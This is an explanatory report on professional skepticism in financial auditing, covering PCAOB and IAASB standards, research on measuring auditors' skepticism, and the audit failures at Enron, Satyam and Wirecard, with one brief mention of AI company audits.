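# Professional Skepticism in Auditing and Its Use as a Model for Auditing AI

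## What auditing standards require of a skeptical auditor

Auditing standards require people who check company accounts to exercise professional skepticism, an attitude that combines a questioning mind with a critical assessment of the evidence for what the company reports. Skeptical auditors do not take managers' word for the figures, but on the most common reading of the rules, they do not start by assuming that managers are lying either. Some proposals for outside audits of artificial intelligence companies now use financial auditing as a model.

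### The audit and its rule-makers

A financial audit is an independent examination of an organization's financial statements, the periodic accounts of what it owns, owes, earns and spends. The managers of the organization being audited (the auditee) prepare the statements. An outside accounting firm examines the records behind them and gives an opinion on whether they present a fair picture under the applicable accounting rules. The International Federation of Accountants' (IFAC) *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200) describes the purpose of an audit as raising the confidence that users such as shareholders and lenders can place in the statements. Auditors look for material misstatements, which are incorrect or missing items that could reasonably sway users' economic decisions. Their opinion gives no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers run it well.

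The auditee pays for the audit, although the people who most need an honest answer are outsiders. The US Supreme Court addressed this tension in 1984 by assigning auditors "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, quotes the passage in its *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024).

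Two bodies write the auditing standards most relevant to this report. One is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US public companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron and other accounting scandals, and the SEC must approve its standards. The board takes the problem of companies paying their own auditors seriously enough to have changed its wording. After commenters complained that the word "client" put auditors in a subservient position, it replaced "audit client" with "company under audit".

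The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) but does not carry out inspections. Auditors use its standards in more than 130 jurisdictions, according to its fact sheet *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). National bodies adopt the standards, sometimes with additions. For example, Australia's *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (AUASB, 2025) marks added paragraphs with the prefix "Aus" and otherwise follows the international version closely.

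Both boards ask for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence in an audit's conclusion. Neither attaches a percentage to it. Auditors reach it by gathering enough relevant and reliable audit evidence, the information on which they base a conclusion, to bring "audit risk" down to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the chance of giving an inappropriate opinion on statements that are materially wrong. It depends on the risk that a material misstatement exists before the audit begins and on detection risk, the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. Textbooks commonly multiply the two:

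audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

An auditor willing to accept an audit risk of 3% could tolerate a 15% chance of missing a misstatement where the prior risk of one was 20%, but only a 5% chance where it was 60%. Riskier accounts therefore require more persuasive evidence. No amount of work can make an auditor certain, partly because accounts contain estimates and partly because forgery and collusion can defeat sound procedures. An audit must also be completed within a reasonable time and budget.

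### Two definitions of one attitude

*AS 1000* (2024), the PCAOB's standard on auditors' general responsibilities, defines professional skepticism as "an attitude that includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment ...". It extends the critical assessment to other information that auditors obtain to comply with PCAOB standards and rules. The IAASB's definition, in ISA 200, also includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of audit evidence, and adds alertness to conditions that may point to misstatement through error or fraud. That wording is some years old but still in force, and IAASB staff quoted it as the current definition in *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025).

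The definitions differ less than the material around them.

| Element | AS 1000 | ISA 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning mind | In the definition | In the definition |
| Critical assessment | Covers audit evidence and other information obtained under PCAOB rules | Covers audit evidence |
| Alertness to possible misstatement | In a list just below the definition | In the definition |
| Evidence against management's account | Auditors evaluate it objectively, along with supporting evidence | Guidance tells auditors to watch for it and question it |
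| Less than persuasive evidence | Not good enough | Not good enough, even if the auditor believes management is honest |
| Management's honesty | Auditors assume neither honesty nor dishonesty | No equivalent rule |
| Bias | Auditors consider management's and their own | Other ISAs deal with it |

Much of what the PCAOB put in the body of its standard appears in explanatory guidance in the international standards. The PCAOB also made skepticism part of "due professional care", the general duty of diligence that every auditor owes. Its standard refers to other information because, as the PCAOB explained when adopting it, an auditor's skepticism extends beyond deciding whether the audit evidence is sufficient and appropriate.

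AS 1000 replaced four older standards: AS 1001 on the auditor's responsibilities, AS 1005 on independence, AS 1010 on training, and AS 1015 on due professional care, which contained the earlier text on skepticism. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote all four, and the PCAOB adopted them in 2003 as interim standards that stayed in place for two decades. AS 1015 already called for a questioning mind and critical assessment, but its wording on honesty was slightly softer. It required auditors to assume neither dishonesty nor "unquestioned honesty", so they could still assume honesty if they were willing to question it, which AS 1000 no longer allows.

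The PCAOB adopted AS 1000 on May 13, 2024, and the SEC approved it on August 20 (PCAOB, 2024). It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, so most companies' 2025 accounts were the first audited under it. Some firms received an extra year to comply, but only with a new deadline for assembling their files, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

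### The revised fraud standard

The more interesting recent changes are in the IAASB's fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025). The board approved the revision in March 2025 and published it that July. It applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so for companies with calendar-year accounts it first covers 2027.

The previous version told auditors to maintain skepticism "notwithstanding" their past experience of management's honesty and integrity. The phrase was meant as a warning, but the board removed it because reminding auditors of good past experience might itself weaken their skepticism. IAASB staff describe the aim as approaching each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". The board also removed a sentence allowing auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. ISA 200 still contains the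 same permission, and staff called the repetition unnecessary. The revised standard also makes clear that auditors need not perform procedures specifically designed to detect inauthentic documents. They must investigate any signs of forgery they come across, but an audit can follow the rules and still miss a forgery that leaves no signs.

The additions are more substantive. Auditors must now stay alert for signs of fraud throughout the audit, and must design their responses to fraud risk without leaning toward evidence that favors management. Before finishing, they must consider whether their assessment of the fraud risks still holds and whether they have enough evidence. They must also learn how the auditee's whistleblower program works, if it has one, and how managers handle allegations made through it. The IAASB also added that the limits of auditing do not justify settling for less than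 persuasive evidence.

### From noticing to recording

The requirements follow the order of the audit, which begins with noticing that something does not fit. ISA 200 directs auditors to watch for audit evidence that contradicts other evidence. Under the revised ISA 240, they must also investigate inconsistent answers from managers, directors, internal auditors or other staff, including when two managers contradict each other. In its October 2022 statement *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the SEC warned against concentrating on the risk of error and overlooking fraud. PCAOB staff tie effective skepticism to industry expertise and knowledge of the particular company. Auditors need to know what ordinary invoices look like in an industry to recognize an odd one.

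Auditors must question the reliability of documents and answers. ISA 200 singles out cases where fraud risk factors exist and a material figure rests on a single document of a kind open to fraud. To check whether a document is authentic, the IAASB suggests asking whether the stated source produced it and had the authority to do so, and whether anyone has improperly altered it since. The warning signs it lists are serial numbers out of sequence, fonts that look wrong, and electronic files whose edit date is later than the date they were presented as final.

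A management representation, a statement by the auditee's managers that something is true, is evidence but not proof. Auditors must obtain several in writing, including one that managers have disclosed any fraud or suspected fraud they know about, though a manager who committed fraud could sign it falsely. If management refuses to give a representation, the refusal is itself audit evidence under ISA 200.

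Auditors must also look for evidence that could show management's account to be wrong, and this requirement most clearly separates skepticism from carefulness. An auditor who asks only for supporting evidence will usually be given some. The revised ISA 240 forbids a bias toward corroborating management's assertions and forbids excluding evidence that may contradict them. Auditors also use two older techniques for this purpose. They compare management's past estimates with what later happened, which can reveal a habit of optimism that no single estimate would show, and they vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests so that managers cannot prepare for them. However, the IAASB says in its companion standard on going concern, which covers whether a company can stay in business, that auditors need not search exhaustively for every possible source of evidence.

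Auditors must do more work when a doubt remains. If a document looks suspicious, they may question managers, bring in an expert, run software that tests authenticity, or contact the third party that supposedly issued it. If the result suggests fraud, they must discuss the matter with an appropriate level of management, and with the board where that makes sense, and evaluate any investigation or remedy the company has started. Unless the matter proves clearly inconsequential, the partner in charge then decides what further work is needed. If a misstatement turns out to be fraudulent, the auditor must reconsider management's other representations and the evidence already collected, since the same people may have supplied it. An auditor who still cannot tell whether the statements are materially wrong must determine how that affects the published opinion and, in exceptional circumstances, consider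 resigning. The auditor does not determine whether fraud occurred in the legal sense.

Finally, auditors must document their reasoning, which gives inspectors evidence of skepticism that they cannot observe directly. Under ISA 200, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand the significant judgments from the file. For fraud, the file must cover the team's discussion of how fraud might happen, the risks it identified and the reasons for its ratings, as well as any suspected fraud, the work that followed and the conclusion. The PCAOB has cut the maximum period for assembling the final file from 45 days to 14, partly to reduce the opportunity for improper alteration.

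### How much to doubt

These steps leave open what an auditor should assume about management at the start. Under the neutral view, the auditor assumes neither honesty nor dishonesty and forms a judgment from the evidence. Under the presumptive doubt view, the auditor assumes some carelessness or dishonesty until evidence shows otherwise.

AS 1000 explicitly takes the neutral view, which has several points in its favor. If most managers are not committing fraud, an assumption of dishonesty will usually be wrong. Audits also depend on cooperation. Under ISA 200, an audit proceeds on the premise that managers will provide all relevant information and unrestricted access to their staff, and the IAASB adds that robust two-way communication helps auditors identify fraud risks. Managers who feel accused from the start have good reason to answer narrowly. A conclusion that follows from the evidence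 is also easier to defend if the auditor did not start out leaning toward it.

Supporters of presumptive doubt can reply that few auditors are neutral in practice. The auditee pays them, they work beside its staff year after year, and nearly all of their earlier audits found no fraud, so even auditors who start out neutral will drift toward trust. Management is also often in the best position to commit fraud, since it can override the controls that would catch anyone else. Finally, missing a fraud is a worse mistake than making a needless check, because it can cost investors their savings, while the check only wastes some hours.

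Mark Nelson, an accounting professor, gave the doubting view its best-known academic form in a 2009 review of the research. He defined auditors as skeptical to the extent that their judgments and decisions reflect a heightened assessment of the risk that an assertion is wrong, given the information they have. A more skeptical auditor therefore needs more convincing. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, observe that researchers commonly measure skepticism this way, by higher risk assessments and a greater demand for evidence. They also find that researchers disagree about what skepticism is, and that researchers' concepts differ from those of regulators. The Hurtt scale, a 30-item questionnaire that treats skepticism as a lasting personal trait, is closer to the neutral view.

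Under Nelson's definition, an auditor who raises concerns about every account looks very skeptical, while one who carefully weighs contradictory evidence and rightly concludes that an account is sound may look credulous. The definition's clause about available information offers some protection against this, but only if somebody can say how much risk the information warranted, which is seldom clear in a real audit.

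Steven Glover and Douglas Prawitt, also accounting professors, proposed in 2013 that the neutral view and presumptive doubt are both points on a continuum from complete trust to complete doubt, and that auditors move along it as the risk of a particular account changes. The revised ISA 240 already works somewhat like this. It requires auditors to start by presuming that revenue carries a risk of fraud, and to treat management's ability to override controls as a fraud risk, whatever they think of the managers. An auditor can therefore be neutral about the people and still be required to doubt two areas where the books are easy to falsify.

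Doubt has drawbacks that the formal concepts of auditing barely cover. ISA 200 excludes from "audit risk" the chance that an auditor wrongly condemns sound statements, on the ground that this risk is ordinarily insignificant. That may be true of the final opinion, because an auditee will contest an unjustified one before it is issued. But doubt also takes time. An auditor who demands a third confirmation of a routine balance raises the fee, delays the report and has less time for the account that needed the attention. Unlimited doubt would make an audit impossible, since any document that might settle a question could itself be false.

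### An illustration: one account and two documents

Some invented numbers illustrate what a starting point can and cannot do. Suppose an account has a 5% chance of being misstated. If the account is right, a supporting document appears 95% of the time, whatever its source. If the account is misstated, a supporting document from management still appears 80% of the time, because managers who misstated the account can usually produce documents to match. One that the auditor obtains directly from an independent bank appears only 5% of the time.

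Out of 10,000 such accounts, 500 would be wrong and 9,500 right. The auditor would receive supporting documents for 9,025 of the right ones. If management is the source, the auditor would also receive them for 400 of the wrong ones, so the chance that a supported account is wrong would be 400 out of 9,425, or about 4.2%. If the bank is the source, the auditor would receive them for only 25 of the wrong ones, and the chance would fall to 25 out of 9,050, or about 0.3%.

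Now let a more suspicious auditor start from 30%.

| Starting chance of misstatement | After management's document alone | After the bank's document alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 4.2% | about 0.3% |
| 30% | about 26.5% | about 2.2% |

Management's document barely changes either auditor's estimate of the chance that the account is wrong. The suspicious auditor ends up more worried than the trusting one but has learned almost nothing about whether this account is among the wrong ones. The bank's document changes both estimates a lot. A suspicious auditor who has it puts the chance at 2.2%, lower than the estimate of a trusting auditor who relied on management. Starting out suspicious cannot replace independent evidence, but it is useful for making an auditor get some.

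Additional documents from management are a poor substitute for one from the bank. Even on the generous assumption that each counts as a separate test, it would take about seventeen of them to match the bank's. ISA 200 also states that a larger quantity of evidence may not make up for poor quality.

The bank's evidence is also more capable of disproving an account, because the auditor learns more when it is missing. An auditor who initially put the chance of misstatement at 5% should raise it to 50% if the bank's document fails to appear, but to only about 17% if management's document is missing.

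This reasoning depends on the bank's independence. If someone at the bank is colluding with management, or if the document attributed to the bank passed through management before reaching the auditor, a false confirmation might also appear 80% of the time, and the second column of the table would match the first.

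## Measuring skepticism in individual auditors

Researchers most often measure an individual auditor's skepticism with the Hurtt scale, which accounting professor Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. She drew on philosophy, auditing standards and earlier research on auditors, and treated skepticism as a combination of six personal characteristics.

### The Hurtt scale

*A Study of Auditors’ Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments* (Quadackers, 2009) explains the role of each characteristic. A questioning mind, suspension of judgment and search for knowledge affect how an auditor examines evidence. Interpersonal understanding helps the auditor judge the people who provide the evidence. Self-esteem and autonomy, which some researchers call self-confidence and self-determination, affect whether the auditor acts on the evidence.

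| Characteristic | Meaning | Items | Reliability in Hurtt's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning mind | Wanting reasons, justification or proof | 3 | 0.67 |
| Suspension of judgment | Waiting for enough information before deciding | 5 | 0.83 |
| Search for knowledge | Curiosity and enjoyment of learning | 6 | 0.86 |
| Interpersonal understanding | Interest in people's motives | 5 | 0.90 |
| Self-esteem | Enough confidence to act on the evidence | 5 | 0.91 |
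| Autonomy | Deciding for oneself when the evidence is sufficient | 6 | 0.76 |

Test takers rate 30 statements about themselves from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One statement is about often questioning what they see or hear, and another is about being easy to persuade. Agreeing with the second suggests less skepticism, so the scorer reverses the answer and a 6 becomes a 1. Eight statements are reverse-scored this way. The total runs from 30 to 180, and a higher total means more skepticism.

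*Expanding The Scope of Professional Skepticism in Qatar* (Awadallah and Saadullah, 2024) reproduces Hurtt's reliability figures, which are values of Cronbach's alpha. This statistic usually falls between 0 and 1 and rises when people answer related items consistently. Researchers commonly want at least 0.70. The whole scale reached 0.86, but the questioning mind fell below that threshold of 0.70. It is the only one of the six characteristics that both auditing boards name in their definitions of skepticism. It also has the fewest items, which tends to lower alpha. Hurtt apparently wrote five items for each characteristic, but she moved two of the questioning-mind items because people's answers to them fitted better with search for knowledge and autonomy.

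The questioning mind therefore contributes at most 18 of the 180 points. Someone who gave the least skeptical answer to all three of its items, and a fairly skeptical 5 to everything else, would score 138, which is above the average of 131.66 among the 181 working auditors in the Netherlands who took the test for Quadackers.

### Tests outside the United States

Awadallah and Saadullah gave the scale to 585 business students at Qatar University, 451 in Arabic and 134 in English. To check the translation, two people who knew nothing about the study translated the Arabic back into English, and two others compared the results with the original. The students' answers were consistent across the scale's items, with an alpha of 0.90 in Arabic and 0.93 in English.

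The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If Hurtt's six characteristics are distinct, six matching groups should appear. Seven groups appeared in each language, and only three matched Hurtt's well. Even three overstates the match, because one of them combines items on self-esteem with items on suspension of judgment, which Hurtt treats as separate.

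Awadallah and Saadullah suspect that culture is responsible, since the mismatch appeared in both languages. Their method may also have contributed. Their version of factor analysis, unlike Hurtt's, forces the groups to be uncorrelated, which is an odd assumption for traits that supposedly form one disposition. The English-speaking sample was also smaller than the 150-person minimum they cite for a 30-item test. They conclude that the scale worked better in Arabic than in English, but this is hard to accept because the English version had the higher alpha and the two sets of groups differed little.

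Other results are more favorable. Researchers surveyed 319 accounting students in Malaysia and concluded that the scale suits such students, although they used 22 modified items instead of the original 30. The Dutch auditors' answers had an alpha of 0.82, which supports the consistency of the total score but does not show that the six characteristics are separate.

Many of these samples consist of students. Dickey, Bell and Beldona (2022), in *An empirical evaluation of future auditors in the U.S.A. and India*, also used the scale on people who had not yet entered the profession. Students are easy to recruit, but most have never had to challenge a finance director whose company pays the audit fee. Their answers can help show whether the scale's items fit together, but reveal little about how auditors behave under pressure.

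### Do scores predict what auditors do?

Psychologists distinguish traits, which are lasting, from states, which are temporary and depend on circumstances. A trusting auditor may become suspicious after finding an altered invoice, and a suspicious one may accept a weak explanation late at night before a deadline. The Hurtt scale measures skepticism as a trait. Nolder and Kadous point out that Hurtt treated the trait as only one influence on behavior and expected circumstances to strengthen or weaken its effect. A weak link between scores and behavior is therefore compatible with her theory, but makes the scores less useful. A review of earlier studies found, on average, no noticeable relation between trait and state skepticism.

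Individual experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Quadackers describes one by Hurtt and colleagues in which auditors with higher scores found more contradictions in a set of working papers and thought of moderately more alternative explanations, but caught fewer mechanical errors. In another study, internal auditors with higher scores wanted to search for more evidence when they saw symptoms of fraud, and training in fraud detection narrowed the gap between high and low scorers.

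Quadackers's own experiment compared the Hurtt scale with other personality tests. He recruited 376 auditors, from junior staff to partners, at the Dutch offices of the four largest accounting firms. They read about a company whose gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, had risen unexpectedly. The chief financial officer attributed the rise to a change in the mix of products sold. About half read that management was cautious and applied its controls strictly, while the rest read that management was aggressive, sometimes relaxed its controls and earned bonuses based on profit.

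The auditors estimated the chance that the officer's explanation accounted for substantially all of the rise, and the chance of fraud. They also listed other possible explanations and budgeted audit hours, knowing that the previous year's work had taken 100 hours. Quadackers counted six results as signs of skepticism: less belief in the officer's explanation, a higher estimated chance of fraud, more alternative explanations, more explanations involving error or fraud, more weight on those explanations, and more hours.

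Each auditor also completed two of four personality tests. The Hurtt scale was taken by 181 auditors, and 291 took a 25-item test by the psychologist Julian Rotter that measures trust in strangers, salespeople, politicians and others. The other two tests measured the need for quick answers and the belief that people control what happens to them.

Quadackers concluded that low trust was the best predictor. His regression results make it possible to compare how much the scores mattered for the estimate of fraud:

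| Difference between auditors | Strong controls | Weak controls |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one standard deviation lower (about 9 points) | 2.7 percentage points higher | 8.5 percentage points higher |
| Hurtt score one standard deviation higher (about 11 points) | 2.2 percentage points higher | 2.0 percentage points higher |

The effect of the Hurtt score on this estimate was not statistically significant. Higher Hurtt scores were associated with more explanations involving error or fraud and, less certainly, with more budgeted hours. But the situation mattered far more than an auditor's score on either test. For an auditor of average trust, reading about weak controls instead of strong ones raised the estimate of fraud by about 23 percentage points.

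The trust test's advantage over the Hurtt scale is also less clear than it looks. More auditors took the trust test, which made small effects easier to detect, and only 96 took both. Quadackers's choice of what to measure also favored the trust test. The case was invented and had no true answer, so more doubt counted as more skepticism, as it does under Nelson's definition. It is unsurprising that distrustful auditors gave more doubtful answers. Nolder and Kadous note that Quadackers and his colleagues later used the Hurtt scale to represent the neutral view and the reversed trust test to represent presumptive doubt. The two tests may therefore measure different things, and if so, we can't say which measures skepticism better without first deciding what skepticism is.

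A further analysis by Quadackers suggests that personality matters even less. Senior auditors were more trusting than their juniors, yet partners made the most skeptical judgments. He suggests that auditors learn to compensate for their trust as they become more senior. Partners may also be more careful because they are responsible for the audit opinion.

### Splitting skepticism into mindset and attitude

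Nolder and Kadous argue that the problem starts with how general the items are. Knowing whether people find learning exciting does little to predict whether they will ask for another document before accepting a particular estimate of bad debts. Psychological research suggests that a disposition predicts behavior better when researchers measure both at the same level of detail. Nolder and Kadous therefore propose measuring skepticism during a specific task and splitting it into a mindset and an attitude.

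A mindset is a way of processing information that suits a particular kind of task. People in a deliberative mindset are still deciding what to do, so they look at a wide range of information and consider both sides. People in an implemental mindset have already decided what to do and concentrate on getting it done. Nolder and Kadous think the deliberative mindset closely matches what auditing standards require, while an auditor who works through a checklist mainly to complete it is in an implemental one.

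Researchers can infer a skeptical mindset from how auditors work. They can plant warning signs in a case file and count how many an auditor finds, or record which documents the auditor opens and the time spent on evidence against management's account. They can also check whether the auditor turns to the most reliable evidence first and gives strong evidence more weight than weak evidence, and they can count and grade the alternative explanations the auditor proposes.

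The attitude consists of the auditor's beliefs and feelings about management's claims and the evidence for them. Researchers can measure the beliefs by asking the auditor how likely it is that revenue is misstated, or how ready he or she is to conclude that a balance is fair. They can measure the feelings by asking how worried the auditor is about an undiscovered misstatement, or how comfortable with the evidence collected so far. Nolder and Kadous include feelings because an auditor may rate a risk as low and still have a nagging doubt, and research on attitudes suggests that people tend to follow their feelings over their beliefs when the two conflict.

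The split reveals a difference between auditors that a risk rating alone would not show. Two auditors may both rate revenue as high-risk, but one has noticed that sales rose while deliveries fell, and the other is vaguely uneasy. The first knows what to test next, while the second may just do more of the usual work.

Quadackers's results fit the split between mindset and belief reasonably well. The Hurtt score was related to how many explanations auditors thought of that involved error or fraud, which is a measure of mindset. Low trust was most clearly related to how likely they thought fraud was, which is a belief. *Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve performance on an accounting estimate task* (2022) uses the same two-part definition.

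However, Nolder and Kadous present a framework without new data showing that it predicts behavior better than the Hurtt scale does. Some of their measures are also rough. Time spent on a document may reflect careful thought or confusion, and they acknowledge that too much evidence can make judgments worse. Planted warning signs work as a measure only in experiments, because nobody knows how many warning signs a real audit contains.

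### Using a questionnaire in hiring

In *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey describe international firms that responded to PCAOB concerns by telling junior auditors their Hurtt scale scores in training and prompting low scorers to be more skeptical. If the scale measures a lasting trait, the prompt probably will not change it, though it may make auditors temporarily more skeptical. Quadackers suggests that firms could also test their staff and use the results to balance skepticism within audit teams.

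An employer could learn from the questionnaire how applicants describe their own curiosity, patience and confidence. A very low score might be worth raising in an interview. Small differences mean little, however. The Dutch auditors' scores had a standard deviation of 10.71 and an alpha of 0.82, and the usual formula gives the typical error in one person's score:

10.71 × √(1 − 0.82) ≈ 4.5 points

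The error in the difference between two people's scores is larger, about 6.4 points. Two applicants would therefore need to score about 13 points apart before an employer could be 95% confident that their underlying scores differed. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly three in five pairs of Dutch auditors would be closer together than that.

Unlike research volunteers, applicants also have a reason to exaggerate their skepticism, and they can easily guess that a would-be auditor should not admit to accepting explanations without further thought. Even an honest high score does not show whether someone understands revenue accounting or would press a manager who had become a friend.

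An employer who cares about those things could borrow from Nolder and Kadous and give applicants a short audit file containing a contradiction. The employer could record which documents they open, whether they look for evidence against management's account, and what they propose to do next. The exercise would take longer to prepare and mark than a questionnaire, and applicants would know that someone was watching. But they would have to find the contradiction, which is harder than agreeing on a questionnaire that they often question things.

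## Why auditors have failed to act on warning signs

Enron's auditors knew that the accounting was risky and approved it anyway. Satyam's auditors let management handle the evidence, and Wirecard's auditors accepted a trustee's word that a bank held the company's money.

### Enron's partnerships

Enron, an energy company in Texas, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profit. It had used partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work.

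A US Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron's collapse found that Andersen had told Enron's directors in 1999 that some of the company's accounting was high-risk. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and the chance that fees would grow to $100 million a year, and decided to keep Enron. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to how Enron accounted for some partnerships, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

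Under the rules then, Enron could leave one of these partnerships out of its accounts only if independent investors had put up at least 3% of the capital and stood to lose it. A skeptical auditor would have checked the partnerships' own records to see whether that money was really at risk, and would have refused to approve the accounts without adequate evidence. A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, concluded in 2002 that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities, although Andersen complained that Enron had withheld crucial documents. In 2008 the SEC accused David Duncan, Andersen's lead partner on the audit, of recklessly failing to see that the accounts he approved were false, and he settled without admitting or denying the accusation.

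Critics have concentrated on the consulting fees, but without them Andersen would still have had $25 million a year to lose.

### Satyam's bank letters

Satyam Computer Services, an Indian technology company, claimed to have more than $1 billion in the bank. Its chairman confessed to fraud in January 2009, and the company later said it had actually held $66 million at the end of September 2008. Cash should be among the easier things to audit, because the auditor can write to the bank to confirm the balance.

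A bank's reply to an auditor's confirmation request counts as independent evidence only if it goes straight to the auditor. Satyam's auditors, Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) together called PW India, let Satyam's managers send the requests and bring back the supposed replies. The auditors were therefore, in effect, relying on management's word. In 2011, the PCAOB found that this practice violated both its standards and the auditors' own plan.

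PW India's auditors also had better evidence and did not use it. Some banks wrote to them directly without being asked. According to a New York Times report republished by TaxGuru, Satyam claimed to have $108.6 million at BNP Paribas in March 2007, but the bank reported $11.2 million. The following year Satyam claimed $152.9 million at Citibank, but the bank reported $330,172. PW India did not follow up. During the 2008 audit, a partner from another PwC firm warned members of the audit team that their confirmation procedures looked substantially deficient, but the team made no changes.

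A skeptical auditor would have called both banks and then written to all the others. The SEC concluded that following the partner's advice could have exposed the fraud that summer. PW India later argued in India that the letters it received directly and those it received through Satyam concerned different accounts. That was possible, but a call to the bank would have shown whether it was true.

The SEC (2011) found the same habit throughout PW India, whose staff "routinely relinquished control" of confirmations to the companies they audited. The firms paid the two US regulators $7.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. Such a widespread habit probably came more from poor training and supervision than from a few gullible individuals.

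### Wirecard's trustee

In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Fast Track Peer Review Report*. A trustee holds the money in an escrow account for someone else, so an auditor can ask both the trustee and the bank about it.

Fortune (2020), citing the Financial Times, reported that between 2016 and 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY, relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee to verify money at OCBC Bank in Singapore. According to an unnamed source in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, the bank received no query from EY about Wirecard in those years. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

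EY may have come close to uncovering the Wirecard fraud in 2016. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, told a Munich court that a confirmation from the trustee, Citadelle, had caused a problem. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that Wirecard's head of accounting then told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle sent Wirecard a second confirmation, for €150 million, the same day. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant. Bellenhaus also testified that in later years he forged bank statements and confirmations in Citadelle's name.

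A skeptical auditor would have asked Citadelle, the trustee, why its answer had changed, and asked OCBC for the balance. Citadelle was an outsider, so its letter looked like independent evidence, but the letter was only a statement about what OCBC held.

Martin Wambach, a special investigator for the German parliament, found that EY had missed signs of fraud risk in its 2014 to 2016 audits of Wirecard and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that Germany's audit regulator concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018. The regulator fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of "public interest" companies.

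In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Wirecard investors could not pursue EY through a single model case, and their lawyers want to resume the individual suits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The Munich criminal court plans to give its verdict in the Wirecard trial on January 14, 2027.

### How common the failure is

More ordinary cases involve optimistic managers rather than forged letters. In 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council fined EY about £4.9 million over its audits of Thomas Cook, a travel company that collapsed in 2019. The regulator criticized EY's work on the value of goodwill (what Thomas Cook had paid for other businesses beyond the value of their identifiable assets) and on the company's ability to stay in business. Both depend heavily on management's forecasts, which an auditor can't confirm with a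 bank and must test by challenging the assumptions behind them.

In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits inspected, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest US firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An audit can also fall short in this way when the accounts are correct, or for reasons other than weak skepticism.

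Mark Beasley and colleagues reviewed 81 cases from 1998 to 2010 in which the SEC sanctioned auditors over alleged fraud at the companies they audited. The SEC cited insufficient skepticism in about 60% of the cases, insufficient evidence in 73% and a lack of due professional care in 67%. The categories overlap, since an auditor who believes management too readily also tends to collect too little evidence.

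### Pressures on the auditor

PCAOB Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 10, *Maintaining and Applying Professional Skepticism in Audits* (2012), lists pressures that can weaken skepticism. Many are commercial. Auditors want to keep the client for years, avoid serious conflict with its managers, score well in satisfaction surveys, hold down costs and sell other services. They also want to issue a clean opinion before the company's filing deadline. Heavy workloads encourage them to rely on the easiest evidence to get, stop gathering evidence too early, and give too much weight to evidence that supports management.

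Familiarity adds to these pressures. Over time, auditors may come to trust managers too much, or put off an unpleasant conversation with them even when the delay could harm investors the auditors have never met.

PCAOB staff warn that much of this bias is unconscious, which makes it hard for auditors to correct in themselves. One of their examples comes from a 2012 disciplinary order against EY. Some of the firm's partners let a company use an exception to the rules on setting aside money for product returns, although its plain wording ruled this out. When the firm's reviewers questioned the decision, several partners agreed that the exception did not support the company's accounting, but they and their colleagues then came up with another, equally deficient justification for the same result.

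The staff also warn firms about promotion and pay. If a firm promotes people for winning business and cutting costs, its auditors will notice.

### When a check finds nothing

Most warning signs have innocent explanations, so a skeptical auditor often spends extra hours and finds nothing wrong. Joseph Brazel, an accounting professor, and his colleagues use the term "costly skepticism" for appropriate checks that add costs but find no misstatement. Such checks are a normal part of the job. Of the auditors who took part in one of their experiments, 26% had never detected a material misstatement.

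*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) tested how supervisors rate a staff member who has investigated an issue. The staff member's judgments and actions were the same in every version, and only the result differed. Supervisors gave lower ratings when the investigation found no misstatement, even though they recognized that investigating had been appropriate. Consulting a superior during the investigation improved the ratings but did not remove the penalty. Practicing auditors expected their own superiors to behave the same way.

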